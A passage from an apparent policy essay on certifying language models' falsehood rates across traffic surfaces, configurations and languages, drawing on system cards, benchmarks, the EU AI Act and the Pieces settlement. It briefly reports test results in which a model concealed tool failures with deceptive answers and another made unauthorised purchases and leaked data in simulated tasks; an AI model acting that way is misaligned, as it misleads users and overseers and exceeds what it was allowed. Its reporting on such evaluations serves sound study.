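Some customers buy directly but on zero-retention terms, under which the developer does not keep their prompts or answers after replying. Hospitals, banks and law firms have good reason to want such terms, and a false answer there may do a lot of harm. The developer can work out from billing records how much these customers use the model, but not what they ask it.

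In consumer chat, the gap comes from settings that users choose. A temporary chat stays out of the user's history and the developer's training data, and some users switch off training on all their conversations. People who use either setting probably differ from other users, in ways that are hard to determine. They may use temporary chats for questions about their health or marriage, and those who switch off training may be more expert than average or may be handling confidential work.

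OpenAI applies this limit in its own safety testing. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it repeated its GPT-5.4 exercise of having the new model rewrite old final answers, this time to forecast disallowed content and misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three new models. It analysed only ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to be used to improve its models, excluded multimodal conversations (those involving images or audio as well as text), and sampled uniformly from the rest. The card's description of the sample does not give the share of traffic these rules removed. OpenAI ran the simulation only for Sol, so there is no such forecast for the cheaper models, Terra and Luna.

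OpenAI tested the method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the result with GPT-5.5's real answers. The simulated rate was typically off by a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misbehaviour. This is a useful check on the simulation, but both sets of answers seem likely to have come from conversations with the same consenting users. If so, the comparison can't show whether the forecast is accurate for everyone else.

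For coding agents, OpenAI instead used traffic from its own staff's work. It warned that the results are better evidence of risk inside the company than of risk in outside use, because the two kinds of traffic differ. For example, OpenAI employees often run the model at its highest reasoning effort, which the company suspects contributed to some of the misbehaviour it saw.

### How far a gap can move the rate

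The error from a coverage gap follows from a short formula. Let m be the missing share, the fraction of eligible answers that the certifier cannot sample. The true rate is an average of the observed and missing parts:

true rate = (1 − m) × observed rate + m × missing rate

Subtracting the observed rate from both sides gives the size of the error:

true rate − observed rate = m × (missing rate − observed rate)

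In the four-surface example, suppose the developer's logs hold only consumer chat, so the observed falsehood rate is 1.0%. The other three surfaces carry 40% of the answers, and their combined rate is 3.25%. The observed rate is therefore 0.40 × (3.25% − 1.0%), or 0.9 percentage points, below the true rate of 1.9%.

The formula does not include the sample size, so a larger sample cannot reduce the error. Missing answers cause no error if they are false as often as the observed ones, however many are missing. They cause little error if few are missing. For example, if 2% of answers are missing and a tenth of those are false, an observed rate of 1.0% is too low by less than 0.2 percentage points.

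A certifier who studied only consenting users would also miss some consumer chat traffic. Suppose the 1.0% falsehood rate for chat describes only those users, while users who opted out receive 20% of chat answers, and 2.5% of the answers they receive are false. Chat's true rate is then 1.3%, which raises the model's overall rate from 1.9% to 2.08%, and the model fails certification.

Leaving out images works in the same way. Multimedia requests made up about 7% of consumer ChatGPT messages in mid-2025, which is only a rough guide to how many conversations OpenAI's rule would exclude. If 7% of a model's eligible answers involved images, and 10% of those answers were false, compared with 1.5% of the rest, leaving them out would lower the measured rate by 0.6 percentage points.

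### Disclosing the gap

The easiest remedy is for the certifier to list the kinds of traffic it could not sample and the approximate share of each. It then either narrows the target population to the traffic it could sample or states that the falsehood rate for the rest is unknown. Developers could supply many of the shares from billing records and message counts, without anyone reading a conversation.

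Disclosing that some traffic is missing leaves its falsehood rate unknown. Even the share of usage is unknown for open-weight copies, so the certificate would have to name the hosts it covers. People may also quote the headline 2% without the list of exclusions. If developers are free to narrow the population, a developer whose API performs badly can exclude it and disclose the exclusion. The certificate would then be accurate but give the API's customers nothing to rely on.

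### Worst-case bounds

A certifier can also bound the true falsehood rate by calculating it with none of the missing answers false and then with all of them false. If 40% of answers are missing and 1.0% of the observed answers are false, the true rate lies between 0.6% and 40.6%. These bounds need no assumption about the missing traffic, but they are nearly useless when the gap is this large.

The missing rate at which the model would fail is more informative. For a 2% threshold it is:

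failing rate = observed rate + (2% − observed rate) ÷ m

The table applies both calculations to an observed rate of 1.0%, ignoring sampling error.

| Missing share | Highest possible true rate | Missing rate at which the model reaches 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | Cannot reach it |
| 5% | 6.0% | 21% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 11% |
| 25% | 25.8% | 5% |
| 40% | 40.6% | 3.5% |

The worst case, in which every missing answer is false, supports a 2% certificate only if about 1% of the answers or fewer are missing, which is unlikely for any large commercial model. But a certifier might reasonably judge that a 5% gap is harmless, because the model would fail only if the missing answers were false 21 times as often as the observed ones. With 40% missing, the margin is much thinner. The model fails if 3.5% of the missing answers are false, and in the invented example 3.25% are.

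To get a narrower range, the certifier has to assume something about the missing traffic, such as that its falsehood rate is no higher than the highest rate found on any surface it can sample. Suppose the certifier can sample consumer chat and the API, and the remaining 15% of answers come from the enterprise assistants and the medical and legal products. Capping the falsehood rate of those answers at the API's 4.0% gives an overall rate of at most 2.2%, and the certifier would have to refuse a model whose true rate is 1.9%. The cap could also be wrong, because the certifier has no data on medical products, and their falsehood rate might be higher than the API's.

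### Sampling by operators

The only way to learn the falsehood rate of the missing answers is to check some of them. For API and cloud traffic, the operator (the business that builds a product on the model) may have records that the developer lacks. The certifier could give each operator a program that picks answers at random from its logs and grades them on the operator's own computers. The program would return only the number of eligible answers and the number that were false, so customers' conversations would stay on those computers.

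The sample need not be large. If the certifier could draw 600 answers at random from the missing 40% and found 20 false, the estimated falsehood rate there would be about 3.3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.9% to 4.8%. Assuming the consumer rate is exactly 1.0% and the answers are independent, the overall rate would then lie between about 1.4% and 2.5%. That range is far narrower than 0.6% to 40.6%, but still too wide to certify the model.

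Chatterji and colleagues handled private data in this way when they compared ChatGPT use with people's occupations. They used a "data clean room", a system that lets two parties run agreed calculations on their combined records without either seeing the other's. The partner had to approve each calculation, and the system returned results only for groups of at least 100 users. If the data had included 99 anaesthetists, the researchers could have seen them only as part of a broader group, such as medical professionals, or not at all. The same minimum in a falsehood audit could hide a small specialist product, which may be the one that most needs checking.

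Operators on zero-retention terms may have asked for those terms because they don't want anyone, including themselves, to store the text. These operators would have to grade each answer as it is produced, which costs more and makes it impossible to re-examine disputed cases. Their grader would also need any documents the model was working from.

The certifier must also trust the operator's count, but the operator has a reason not to discover or reveal that its product misinforms people. To help check the count, the certifier can send its own test questions through the product and see whether they appear in the log. It can also compare the number of requests in the log with the number on the operator's bill.

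Neither check helps with operators who refuse to take part. Suppose that operators with 60% of the invented model's API traffic agree to sampling, and 2% of their answers are false. Operators with the other 40% decline, and 7% of their answers are false. The true API rate is still 4.0%, but the certifier measures 2.0% and calculates an overall rate of 1.4% instead of 1.9%. Developers could make sampling a condition of their API contracts, but they might lose customers to a competitor that did not. A random selection of consumers who have opted out could be invited to share some conversations, perhaps for payment. Those who accept may again have the least to hide, so the certifier should report how many refused and apply the failing-rate formula to their share.

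## Separate rates for chat, API and enterprise products

The invented model gives false answers 1.0% of the time in consumer chat and 4.0% of the time through the API, although the model is the same in both. Real models show similar gaps. Customers use a model together with the tools it can call, the computing time it gets for each answer, and the operator's instructions and documents. Changing any of these can change the falsehood rate. The questions differ too, since a tax firm's clients don't ask the same things as people using a chat app at home.

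### Web search

A language model with web search can look up a name or a date and find out about events after its training ended, while a model without it answers from what it retained of its training text. OpenAI noted in the GPT-5 system card that browsing is on by default in ChatGPT, while "many API queries do not use browsing tools". It therefore tested GPT-5 with and without browsing on two public sets of questions. LongFact questions call for detailed answers about broad concepts or particular objects, such as people and places, and FActScore consists of requests for biographies of notable people.

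The table gives the share of claims that were false, taken from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. The mini and nano models are smaller, cheaper versions of gpt-5-thinking.

| Model | Search | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | On | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking | Off | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
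| gpt-5-thinking-mini | On | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | Off | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | On | 0.9% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | Off | 0.9% | 3.1% | 7.8% |
| o3 (older model) | On | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| o3 (older model) | Off | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |

gpt-5-thinking would meet a 2% per-claim threshold on all three sets with search on, but would fail on biographies with search off. The simple average of the three sets is 0.8% with search and 2.1% without, so the search setting also determines whether the model passes on average.

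Switching search off makes little difference to gpt-5-thinking's error rate on questions about broad concepts, which many web pages explain, but nearly quadruples it on biographies, where an answer needs many dates and places. According to a Nature article excerpted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do*, GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of its citations to academic literature wrong.

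*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast on harder questions. The test used 950 opening questions on law, academic research, medical guidelines and programming, and a second language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The tested models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and an automated judge opened the cited sources, including PDFs, to check whether they supported the claims. For programming, the judge instead looked for invented software packages and functions, and counted whole responses rather than claims.

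| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

These rates are far higher than OpenAI's, but they do not measure how often the models state falsehoods in ordinary use. Fan and colleagues chose difficult questions and counted even a true claim as hallucinated if its citation was wrong or did not support it. The judge agreed with human annotators on only 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim. The difference between the rates with and without search is more useful than the rates themselves.

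Search lowered the average for both models, though GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse on law with search and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming. Both of those differences are small enough to be noise. GPT-5.2-thinking had the lower average without search, but Opus 4.5 had the lower average with it. A business that chose between them using a certificate for consumer chat, where search is usually on, could pick the worse model for an API product without search.

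On research questions, search cut the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a wrong or invented reference from 28.1% to 6.4%. The share of claims that the cited source did not support fell from 73.8% to 51.6%, so more than half were still unsupported. Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to the models being unable to open many papers, which were available mainly as PDFs. The effect of turning search on can therefore vary a lot, depending on which pages the tool can reach and read.

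### Reasoning effort, model size and routing

An operator also chooses how much computing to pay for. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers*, API customers can choose among three sizes of the model, set the length of its answers and reduce its reasoning effort to "minimal" to get faster replies. More reasoning usually costs more, so an operator who answers millions of routine questions has a reason to choose less.

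Less reasoning can produce more errors, but it doesn't always. On the law questions, Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate was about 45% at low, medium and high effort. Higher effort tended to produce longer answers with more claims, which gave the models more chances to be wrong.

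The difference in error rate between reasoning settings can also change from one model to the next. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged for errors, and that the improvement was largest at the lowest reasoning settings. A certifier who had measured how much low reasoning effort raised Sol's error rate could not assume the same increase for Astra.

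When OpenAI launched GPT-5, a "router" in ChatGPT sent each question either to gpt-5-main, which answered most of them, or to gpt-5-thinking. It chose based on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the tools needed and requests such as "think hard about this". Users who reached their usage limit got smaller versions of both models. API customers got direct access to gpt-5-thinking and its smaller versions. A certificate for "GPT-5" would therefore have covered different models in ChatGPT and in the API.

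Routing can change a product's falsehood rate even if the models stay the same. In OpenAI's test on ChatGPT traffic, 11.6% of gpt-5-main's answers and 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's contained a major error. If the questions sent to each model were equally hard, the overall rate would be 10.2% with 80% of questions going to gpt-5-main, and 8.2% with 50%. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as users switching models, so the split could change from week to week.

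### Instructions, documents and questions

Operators write instructions that the model receives with every question. OpenAI includes a standard set in its own products, partly to prevent deceptive answers, but it ran its deception tests on Astra without them to measure the model's baseline behaviour. The results may therefore reflect API use better than ChatGPT use, although API customers can write similar instructions.

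Instructions can have a large effect. OpenAI also tested its models on simulated office tasks and counted bad outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and data leaks. GPT-5.6 Sol caused a bad outcome in 18.8% of tasks, but in only 8.0% when its instructions included a policy on when to ask the user for approval. For Astra, the policy reduced the rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%. These tests measured harmful actions rather than false statements, but they show that an instruction can affect one model much more than another. Instructions can also raise the rate of false statements, as when strict output formats made GPT-5.2 Thinking invent answers about missing images.

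Tools sometimes fail, and the model may hide the failure. When OpenAI made every call to the browsing tool return an error, GPT-5.2 Thinking gave deceptive answers 9.1% of the time. An operator's customers could get answers without search even when search is switched on, so a certifier needs to record whether each search returned anything.

Many enterprise products use retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages in the operator's documents and passes them to the model with the question. Good documents help, but the model can still misread them. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that GPT-5 was 69.6% accurate with supplied documents, 55.8% from memory and 77.7% with web search. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher from memory (76.4%) than with documents (69.0%). Each setting used different questions, so some of these gaps may reflect question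 difficulty rather than the value of the documents.

Models that differ a lot in open conversation may differ little when they work from documents. Vectara, which sells document-search products, measured a hallucination rate of 1.4% for GPT-5 and 1.49% for GPT-4o on its test of "grounded" answers, according to TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*. OpenAI had found a much larger gap between GPT-4o and either GPT-5 model on real ChatGPT traffic. The two tests aren't comparable, but a law firm that only summarises its own files would probably gain less from upgrading than OpenAI's ChatGPT figures suggest.

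The subject of the questions also matters. In a separate test with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about obscure artworks and research papers and about invented ones. The models declined more often when the item was invented and guessed more often when it was obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item appears in the training text just often enough to make a guess worthwhile. A manufacturer's help desk is in the same position when customers ask about an old model of pump, unless its documents cover that pump.

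Conversation length can also make rates differ between products. Hallucination rates rose in later turns on the three subjects that required citations, partly because models repeated their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared later. In programming, rates fell in later turns because the follow-up questions tended to be narrower. A chat product with long conversations could therefore have a different rate from an API product that answers one question at a time, even with identical settings.

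### One certificate, or one per surface

A certifier could issue one certificate for the whole model, one for each product, or one for a stated range of configurations. To compare these options, suppose the invented model's API customers fall into three groups whose average falsehood rate is the 4.0% used so far.

| API operators (invented example) | Share of API answers | Falsehood rate |
|---|---|---|
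| Full-size model with search | 40% | 1.5% |
| Full-size model without search | 40% | 4.0% |
| Small model without search | 20% | 9.0% |

Under a single certificate, the model passes with a falsehood rate of 1.9%. The main advantage of this approach is that every answer counts, so the developer can't improve the result by leaving out a surface with a high rate. But an operator that runs the small model without search could advertise a certificate for "under 2%" while 9.0% of its own answers were false. That operator would also have no reason to lower its rate, because its customers would see the same certificate either way.

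Issuing one certificate per surface fixes part of this. Consumer chat and the enterprise assistants pass, while the API and the medical and legal products fail. Chat users now have a figure that describes chat. The API result is less useful because many different products use the API. Operators that use the full-size model with search have a falsehood rate of 1.5%, below the threshold, but they can't get a certificate, however careful they are, because other companies' products raise the API average to 4.0%.

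The API's average falsehood rate also changes with its mix of customers. If a large company whose product uses a small model switched to a competitor, the API's rate would fall and every remaining operator would appear to have improved. Certifying each surface separately therefore works best where the developer controls the settings, as in its own chat app.

### A certificate that operators inherit

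Alternatively, the certificate could cover a range of configurations, and any operator within that range could use it. For the invented model, the range might be the full-size model with search on and at least medium reasoning effort. Operators in the first group could then use the certificate, but those in the other two groups could not. Certified answers, including those from consumer chat and the enterprise assistants, would make up 80% of the total. An operator in the second group could qualify by switching search on.

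Developers already extend test results from one configuration to another. OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro, which runs the same model as gpt-5-thinking with more computing in parallel. It judged the gpt-5-thinking results to be "strong proxies". For GPT-5.5, OpenAI generally applied the base model's results to the Pro version too, but tested Pro separately where it judged that the setting could materially change the risk. An independent certifier would need to show that a result also applies to the new configuration, especially when that configuration uses less computing than the tested one.

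Testing every configuration is impractical. Three model sizes, four levels of reasoning effort, three answer lengths and search on or off already make 72 combinations, before any instructions or documents. A certifier can't rely on the cheapest settings being the worst, so it should also test the default settings, the most popular ones and a random selection of the rest. In the HalluHard results, GPT-5.2 did worse at medium effort than at low, and search didn't always help. Chance may explain some of this, since the claims at each setting came from only 100 conversations.

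If operators are to inherit the result, every tested configuration has to pass, and the developer should narrow the range of configurations until they all do. Suppose the certifier tests four configurations and finds falsehood rates of 1.2%, 1.5%, 1.8% and 2.7%. If the certificate is based on the average, 1.8%, an operator that chose the last configuration would inherit a certificate that its own product doesn't meet.

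The certificate must also record the exact settings the certifier used. OpenAI published health scores for Astra on 3 September 2026 and corrected them on 22 September because it had tested its own model with the wrong settings. An outside certifier could make the same mistake.

### What takes an operator outside the range

An operator can change its logo or its assistant's name without affecting the certificate. Other changes could invalidate it:

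| Operator's change | Why it matters | Who can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Switches search off or limits it to a few sites | GPT-5's error rate on biographies rose from 1.0% to 3.7% without search | Developer, from the settings of each request |
| Uses a smaller model or less reasoning | Without search, nano made about twice as many errors as the full-size model on biographies | Developer, from the settings of each request |
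| Retrains the model on its own data | The certifier tested a different model | Developer, if it did the retraining |
| Forbids the model to decline | The model has to guess | Developer, if the contract lets it scan instructions |
| Replaces search with its own documents | Outdated documents produce false answers | Operator |
| Moves to a new subject | The certifier tested other questions | Operator, or the certifier from the product's description |

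Longer answers are more likely to contain a falsehood. If 0.5% of claims are false and errors are independent, an answer with four claims has a 2.0% chance of containing a falsehood, and one with eight claims has a 3.9% chance. An operator that asks for longer answers could therefore go from just passing to failing, even if the model is no less accurate per claim.

The developer could check many of these conditions automatically, because each API request specifies the model, the reasoning effort and the tools. It could then label every answer as inside or outside the certified range. This would catch an operator that usually uses the full-size model but switches to a smaller one when traffic is heavy.

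For instructions and documents, the operator could run a short test on its finished product. Suppose the certified rate for the range is 1.5%. The operator sends 500 questions, drawn from the same kind of traffic the certifier used, through its product and should expect about 7 or 8 false answers. If it finds 15 or more, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, something in the product is probably raising the rate, and the operator should stop using the certificate until it finds the cause. Passing doesn't prove the product's rate is under 2%, but the test would catch a broken search tool or a badly written instruction.

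### Who should hold the certificate

The developer can change the model but usually can't see the operator's documents or all of its instructions, while the operator can see these but can't change the model. The EU's AI Act, which divides responsibility for AI between companies, offers a partial template for dividing it here.

The Act calls a company a "provider" if it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. Suppose a software company builds a tool for screening job applicants on another company's language model and sells it to employers. The software company is the provider of the screening tool and the employers are deployers. The developer of the language model is the provider of a "general-purpose AI model", with separate duties. (The Act also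 uses the word "operator", but for all of these roles and several others.)

The provider of a high-risk system, such as a tool for screening applicants, will have to declare the system's level of accuracy and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. It will also have to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law, such as many medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

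The Act links accuracy to a system's "intended purpose", though it doesn't set a maximum error rate or mention a falsehood rate. The intended purpose is the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions that it specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider of the screening tool has to declare how accurate the tool is at screening applicants. A certificate for a language model averaged over homework, recipes and code would not provide that figure.

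Under the Act, a company that changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk also becomes its provider, with the provider's duties. The original provider then has to cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A falsehood certificate could work similarly. An operator that stays within the range would rely on the developer's certificate, and one that leaves it would have to obtain its own or go without. The certificate's rule would have to cover more kinds of change than the Act's, though, because a history website that switches search off may become less accurate without becoming high-risk.

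The developer should hold the certificate for the range, since it controls the model and can spread the cost over thousands of customers. A three-person company that adds a chatbot to its booking site couldn't afford its own audit. An operator should hold a separate certificate when its product depends on the operator's own documents or serves a specialised purpose such as medicine or law.

For products that use documents, the certifier should report both the overall falsehood rate and the rate of falsehoods caused by the model's own errors. Suppose a hospital's assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 10 are false because the model misread a document and 15 because the document was out of date. The overall rate is 2.5%, and the model's own rate is 1.0%. Patients need the overall rate, because an answer based on an old dosage table can hurt them even if the model copied the table correctly.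 The hospital also needs the model's own rate, because replacing the model would not fix the other 15 answers.

### The Pieces settlement

Texas has already brought a case over the advertised hallucination rate of one specialised product. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold generative AI that summarised patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. According to the Texas Attorney General, at least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces patient data in real time.

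In September 2024 Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies. His investigation had found that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the accuracy and safety of its products. Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had not misrepresented its hallucination rate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Under the agreement, which Healthcare Dive described as an "assurance of voluntary compliance", Pieces paid nothing but accepted stricter requirements for its future marketing. The law firm Manatt noted in *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* that Texas had needed no new AI law to act.

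Pieces settled, so no court decided whether the rate was wrong. A hospital would still have had trouble using the advertised figure because it did not specify a unit. If it meant 1 per 100,000 claims and a summary contained 50 claims, about one summary in 2,000 would have a severe error. If it meant 1 per 100,000 summaries, severe errors would be 50 times rarer. Pieces also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is the same number under another name, so a buyer would need definitions of "severe" and "critical" to know what each rate excluded.

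Such a low rate is also difficult to demonstrate. Even a checker who found no severe errors would have to examine about 300,000 summaries to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 per 100,000. Those summaries would have to come from hospitals with records and patients similar to the customers'. A certificate inherited from the underlying language model would not have helped the hospitals much, because they needed the rate for Pieces' summaries of their own patients. Pieces was the company best placed to measure that rate, and an independent check would have protected both Pieces and the hospitals.

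### The case against splitting

Each surface or configuration needs its own sample to get a separate certificate, so four certificates could take roughly four times as much checking as one. A developer with many products might give up on certification altogether, leaving the public with less information than a single average would have provided.

The public might also misread separate certificates. Few people know whether a bank's assistant uses a full-size model or searches the web. If the bank advertised that its assistant was "built on a certified model", the statement could be true even though the assistant itself was outside the certified range. A certifier can correct this problem by requiring each operator to show whether its own product is covered. A single average rate is easier to explain, but it would not describe the bank's assistant, however it was labelled.

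The most serious objection to separate rates is that developers would certify only their best-performing products. They already have reasons to present models at their best. OpenAI, for example, ran its launch comparison for GPT-5.2 Thinking at maximum reasoning effort. If each product were certified separately, the hypothetical developer could submit consumer chat and the enterprise assistants, never submit the API, and advertise itself as certified.

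A certifier could prevent this by refusing to certify any surface unless the developer submits all of them. It would then publish the full list, with each surface's share of answers and either its rate or the words "not certified". The developer's advertising would have to name the certified surface, for example "certified for consumer chat" rather than just "certified". Requiring every surface gives up some of the savings from testing only a few, but a rough estimate for the API is enough to warn its customers.

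Developers could also choose the range of configurations to suit themselves. The certifier should fix the range before testing, because a developer who set it after seeing the results could keep only the settings that happened to do well. A developer might also limit the range to its most expensive settings, so that operators would have to pay more to inherit the certificate. The range should therefore include the API's default settings. If the defaults fail, the certifier should report this on the certificate next to the passing result, since operators who never change the defaults are probably the least likely to test their own products.

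## Separate rates for languages and national markets

Even with every setting fixed, a consumer chat product answers people in dozens of languages, and a single falsehood rate averages over all of them. Suppose the invented model, whose overall rate is 1.9%, is released in another language, which soon accounts for 1% of all answers. If 10% of the answers in that language are false, the overall rate rises only to 1.98%, and the model still passes the 2% limit. The model would fail only if the rate in the new language exceeded 11.9%. If the language accounted for only 0.1% of all answers, the model would pass even if every answer in that language were false.

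A model with a valid certificate can still give many false answers in a language that makes up a small share of its usage. One percent of the messages that ChatGPT's consumer users sent each week in mid-2025 would be 180 million. If a language had that share, half of the replies were eligible, and 10% of those were false, its speakers would receive 9 million false answers a week.

### Hallucination in 30 languages

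It is hard to establish how much a real model's falsehood rate differs between languages, and the studies disagree. Ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš compared 30 languages in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025). They chose 25,685 Wikipedia articles in those languages and had GPT-4 write questions that each article could answer. They then put the 51,133 questions to 11 small open models. A separate detector model compared each answer with the article and marked the tokens it judged to be hallucinated.

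The detector makes mistakes, so the researchers corrected its count for each language:

estimated rate = (precision × flagged tokens) ÷ (recall × all tokens)

Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector flags. Each model's average hallucination rate across all the languages was between about 7% and 12% of tokens. By language, the rate was lowest in Sindhi, at 5.83%, and highest in Hebrew, at 16.81%. Smaller models generally hallucinated more, and so did models that officially support more languages.

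The result for Sindhi is surprising because its Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles, so one would expect models to know the language badly. Across the 30 languages, ul Islam and colleagues found no correlation between the hallucination rate and the amount of text available, measured by either the number of Wikipedia articles or the language's share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages.

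The evidence for that finding is weaker for small languages than for large ones. Human annotators labelled errors in only five languages (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish), all with plenty of text. For the other 25, the researchers measured the detector's precision and recall on errors that GPT-4 had inserted. Suppose the detector flags 6% of the tokens in one language, and its precision and recall on the inserted errors are both 80%. The estimated rate is then 6%. If the detector catches only 40% of the errors that models make naturally, with the same precision, the true rate is 12%.

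The researchers checked for this problem in the five languages with human labels, where estimates based on inserted errors correlated strongly (0.83) with estimates based on the labels. This is good evidence for German but little evidence for Sindhi. The articles also had to be at least 2,000 characters long and have a good record of edits by many people, so the questions dealt with subjects that each Wikipedia covers well, while real users also ask about other subjects.

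Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, had models write biographies in 19 languages and compared them with Wikipedia. As one would expect, hallucination rates varied, especially between languages with a lot of text and languages with little. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, tested five models in English, Danish, German and Icelandic, and also found consistently higher rates in the languages with less text, above all Icelandic. The smallest model hallucinated at least once in up to 60% of its answers.

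The disagreement probably doesn't come from the difference in units, although ul Islam and colleagues counted tokens and Thoresen and Smart's 60% is a share of answers. Models write longer answers in the languages they know best, which gives them more chances to make an error per answer, so counting answers should make the large languages look worse. Thoresen and Smart still found Icelandic worst. But they tested only four languages, and error rates in four languages could easily follow language size even if rates across 30 do not. A certifier can't safely assume that a language with more text has a lower rate, or a higher one.

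Newer and larger models may have closed much of the gap between the biggest languages. On Artificial Analysis' *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark*, the top score is 95 in English and 94 in both Chinese and Hindi. But a model can choose right answers equally well in two languages and still be easier to mislead in one of them. *SWORD* (2026) tested whether models rejected false statements in eight widely spoken languages, generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Some models with similar accuracy across languages on ordinary questions did much worse on the false statements in Asian languages, mainly East Asian ones. In some models, this gap reached 28 percentage points, about half of the score in the better language. People often include mistaken beliefs in their questions, so a falsehood rate based on real traffic would reflect some of this weakness.

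### News questions in 14 languages

Products with web search might depend less on what a model learned in training. The largest test of such products across languages is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries put a shared set of 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists graded 2,709 answers in 14 languages and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them and a significant accuracy problem in 20%.

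The accuracy figure ranged from 8% at one broadcaster to 40% at another. Each broadcaster graded only about 120 answers, so some of this spread is chance. If the true rate were 20% everywhere, nearly all the figures would fall between about 13% and 27%. The actual range is much wider, so chance doesn't explain all of it.

Language may not explain the differences between broadcasters' figures. The EBU warned that it had not designed the study to compare languages or countries. Some journalists may have graded more strictly than others, despite efforts to align them. Each broadcaster also told the assistants to use its own news where possible, and some broadcasters' websites may be easier for the assistants to read. A future round could partly separate these causes by comparing broadcasters that share a language. For example, ARD and ZDF are both German, so neither language nor country could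 explain a gap between their figures. Radio France and Radio-Canada both publish in French but in different countries, so country could explain a gap between their figures but language could not.

In its press release, the EBU described the problem as systemic and not tied to language or market. This is fair in that, for every broadcaster, at least 26% of answers had a significant problem. But the rates could still differ, and a certifier would have to assume they were equal before using one rate for every language.

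Assistants were significantly less likely to omit all source links when they answered in English, and measuring this difference did not require journalists' judgement. The Georgian broadcaster GPB complained that most answers relied on English-language summaries although it had asked the assistants to use its own site. Georgian readers may therefore be getting Georgian news second-hand from English summaries.

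The readership research group Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa repeated the study in Polish and presented the results in January 2026. Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026) reports that they were close to the results in other languages. The EBU wants to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The assistants have changed a lot since the journalists graded them, so the study is better evidence that rates need to be measured by language than it is of the current rates. The EBU has asked AI companies to publish their own results regularly by language and market.

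### Graders that read some languages badly

Governments have also tested models across languages, mainly to see whether safety measures work in each one. An international network of AI safety institutes began with a pilot in November 2024. According to a summary by Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, the pilot confirmed that multilingual testing was possible and that the institutes needed to agree on methods.

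Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report the network's second test. Singapore's institute ran two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on prompts in ten languages. The institutes had translated more than 6,000 prompts for the test, which were meant to draw out harmful material such as help with crimes. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than the English results, and within about 10 to 15% of them. The test did not measure falsehoods, but the annotators noted more hallucination and gibberish in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. These remarks come from a small number of annotators, but they fit better with Thoresen and Smart's results than with those of ul Islam and colleagues.

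A second language model graded the answers, and native speakers then checked its judgements. Vij and colleagues concluded that the automated judge was a promising starting point but still needed human oversight, especially in subtle cases. A falsehood certificate would probably also need automated grading because of the number of answers, and differences between languages could cause serious errors in that grading.

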